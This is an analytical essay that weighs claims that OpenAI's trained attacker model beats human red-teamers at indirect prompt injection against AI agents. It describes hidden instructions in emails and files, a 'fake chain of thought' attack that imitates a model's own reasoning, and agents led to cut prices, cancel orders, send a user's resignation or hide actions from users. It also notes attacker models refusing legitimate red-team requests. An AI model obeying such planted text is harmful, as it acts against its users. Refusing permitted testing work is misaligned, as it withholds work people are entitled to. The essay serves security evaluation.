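To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI used a public competition from 2025, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models working as agents (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The competitors hid instructions in emails, files, web pages and other material that the agents read. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. The organisers asked companies to switch off any filters, so the competitors, like GPT-Red, attacked only the models.

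OpenAI made its own copy of the test, removed the human attacks and had its models write new ones against GPT-5.1. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without access to the target, it did about as well as people. It did much better when it could try attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did best. *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

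The 13% is hard to match with the results of the competition itself:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of human attempts that succeeded, by model | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded, by model | 35% to 100% |
| OpenAI's figure for people against GPT-5.1 | 13% |

The 13% is most likely the average success rate of a set of human attacks that OpenAI ran on GPT-5.1. It is too high to be the share of all attempts that succeeded. If it were the share of scenarios in which somebody beat GPT-5.1, it should have been at least 35%, unless OpenAI's copy contained an unusually hard selection of scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues compiled a set of human attacks from 2,679 that had each beaten at least one model. If OpenAI used that set, many of the attacks had been written for other models.

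GPT-Red's 84%, by contrast, is for attacks it had revised against GPT-5.1 before submitting them. The comparable human figure would be the share of scenarios in which a person with the same number of trials found a working attack. Neither OpenAI nor the competition's organisers published that figure, and it could be far above 13%. If every human attack had an independent 13% chance of working, 20 attacks would produce at least one success in 94% of scenarios. The real share would be lower, because some scenarios are much harder than others.

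Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as beaten if any of the human competitors succeeded, which favoured people. This may partly explain why people came out ahead in their study and far behind in OpenAI's.

GPT-Red had other advantages over the human competitors. It had trained against earlier OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5, possibly including GPT-5.1, whereas the competitors saw each model under a random name. GPT-5.1 joined the competition only for the second of the two main rounds. In its trial runs, GPT-Red can see everything the defender did and how probable each token was. Wallace and colleagues also don't say whether their copy of the test kept the competition's requirement that the agent hide the attack from the user, which is harder to achieve than getting the agent to act.

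The comparison between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 is more reliable, because both are models and worked under the same conditions. GPT-Red had a higher success rate with the same number of trial runs. In another test, both had to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Training evidently improved the attacker, though its lead over people is uncertain.

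### Whether GPT-Red found what people had missed

Wallace and colleagues warn that their result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it doesn't consider. Their test could not have detected this advantage because it fixed the scenario, the goal and the location of the attack, so attackers could choose only the text. A person testing a filter might notice, for example, that the filter doesn't check the names of attached files. An attacker model that may only change the body of an email would not find that gap.

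OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack, the "fake chain of thought". The attacker writes text that looks like the target model's own private reasoning, so that the model treats the text as a conclusion it has already reached. These attacks succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1.

But people were already using fake reasoning in the 2025 competition. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the competitors' attacks into 27 strategies, and fake reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3% of nearly 14,000 uses. GPT-Red may have found the idea independently and developed much better versions of it.

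GPT-Red also beat a live agent, Vendy, which runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. To do the same, an outsider would first have to build a good enough simulation.

### Old human attacks and new automated ones

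OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When Wallace and colleagues ran the old human attacks on the new model, none succeeded. The grader recorded one success, but a person checked it and found that the grader was wrong. GPT-Red still succeeded in just under 4% of its attempts in the same kind of scenario.

GPT-Red could try its attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them, but the human attacks dated from 2025 and nobody had adapted them to GPT-5.6. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GPT-Red can find weaknesses that people can't.

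Old attacks are much less effective when reused, even if the target hasn't improved. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, up to half failed. Attacks that work on weak models also seldom work on stronger ones. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

Replaying old attacks can make a model look safer than it is against people who can try new ones. Only 2.5% of the whole collection of old attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but people attacking it live had succeeded in 35% of scenarios. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts attacks and the other counts scenarios. The replay could also understate how vulnerable GPT-5.6 is to live attackers.

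There is also a bias in the other direction, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. An equally skilled attacker with a different style might succeed more often than GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues tried to test for this by leaving some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and some kinds of task, out of the training. GPT-5.6's success rate on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. The tests were deliberately hard, and grading errors may have lowered the scores, but the results are much less reassuring than a failure rate below 4%.

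OpenAI's announcement also gives a failure rate of 0.05% for GPT-Red's direct injections. Wallace and colleagues report a rate of 4.1% on a separate collection of fake-reasoning attacks, about 80 times as high. Readers need the rate for each kind of attack to know what still gets through.

For a fair comparison, OpenAI could invite people to attack GPT-5.6 live, with the same number of trials and the same scoring as GPT-Red. It could also replay old attacks from both people and GPT-Red. A filter's owner could easily make the same unfair comparison by testing a repaired filter on last year's human attacks while a model writes new ones against it. The model would probably look better than the people even if it were no more skilled.

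### Two earlier claims for automation

OpenAI had already claimed in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) that a trained attacker found attacks its human testers had not. The target was the agent in OpenAI's Atlas web browser. The attacker learned by reinforcement learning and could try each attack on a simulator, which showed it the agent's reasoning and actions. In one example, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made it send the user's resignation to their chief executive.

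OpenAI reports that the attacker used some strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. This is one of the most direct claims that a model found gaps people had missed, but the post offers little evidence for it. It omits the number of new strategies, how OpenAI decided they were new, how many people took part in the human campaign and for how long, and whether those people found strategies that the model missed. The attacker could also read reasoning that OpenAI hides from outsiders, so part of its advantage may have come from that access.

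The security company Dreadnode has more detailed figures, but they compare people working with and without automation, not a trained attacker with human red teams. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 of the company's online challenges, many of which involve getting a language model to reveal a secret. People who used automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

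"Automated" here means that a script appeared to be sending the messages, all of which a person could have written. Mulla and colleagues also counted people who combined scripts with manual work as automated. This larger group solved 63.1% of its challenges, while people who used only scripts solved 76.9%. The study therefore can't show whether models write better attacks than people.

The comparison can't separate automation from persistence either. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. The researchers classified sessions partly by message count, initially labelling any with ten or fewer as manual, so somebody who gave up after five messages would normally have counted as a manual failure. People who can write scripts may also be more skilled to begin with. On the other hand, Mulla and colleagues point out that people tend to use automation on harder challenges, which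 would make it look less effective than it is.

One of the paper's main figures is that successful manual attempts were 5.2 times as fast as automated ones, but the medians it gives, 1.5 and 11.6 minutes, make them 7.7 times as fast. People mostly use scripts when a challenge has no quick solution, so the difference in speed is weak evidence of how the methods compare.

### When the attacker model refuses

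*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that Dreadnode has since built to run the whole test. A person states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent selects attacks from more than 45 methods, runs them and reports the results. In about three hours, it ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout, with a success rate of about 85%.

The agent sometimes refuses to work because the model running it can mistake a legitimate test for a harmful request, Dheekonda told Help Net Security in *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. The best-protected models decline to write attacks involving sensitive subjects such as self-harm or weapons, so Dreadnode used a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI as the attacker. The same model also judged the attacks, so any misunderstanding of what counted as harmful could have affected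 both the attacks and their scores.

An attacker model's refusals can make a filter look safer than it is. Suppose a tester asks for 100 payloads on a sensitive subject. The model refuses 60 times and writes 40 payloads, and the filter misses 8 of them. The filter's miss rate is 20%, but if the tester counts refusals as failed attacks, it falls to 8%. The error is largest for the subjects the model refuses most often, which are likely to be those where a missed payload would do the most harm.

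The tester should therefore record refusals separately and report them by subject. This corrects the rate but doesn't supply the missing payloads, which may have been harder to catch. The tester needs a person or an attacker model that refuses less, like the bank's, to write those. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack but keeps it inside the company, so outsiders can't use it on their own filters or repeat the comparison with human red teams.

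Dheekonda and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not formally compare the agent's choice of attacks with human experts' choices. They base their claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours on experience, not on a timed comparison with people. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and new kinds of target with few known attacks to copy.
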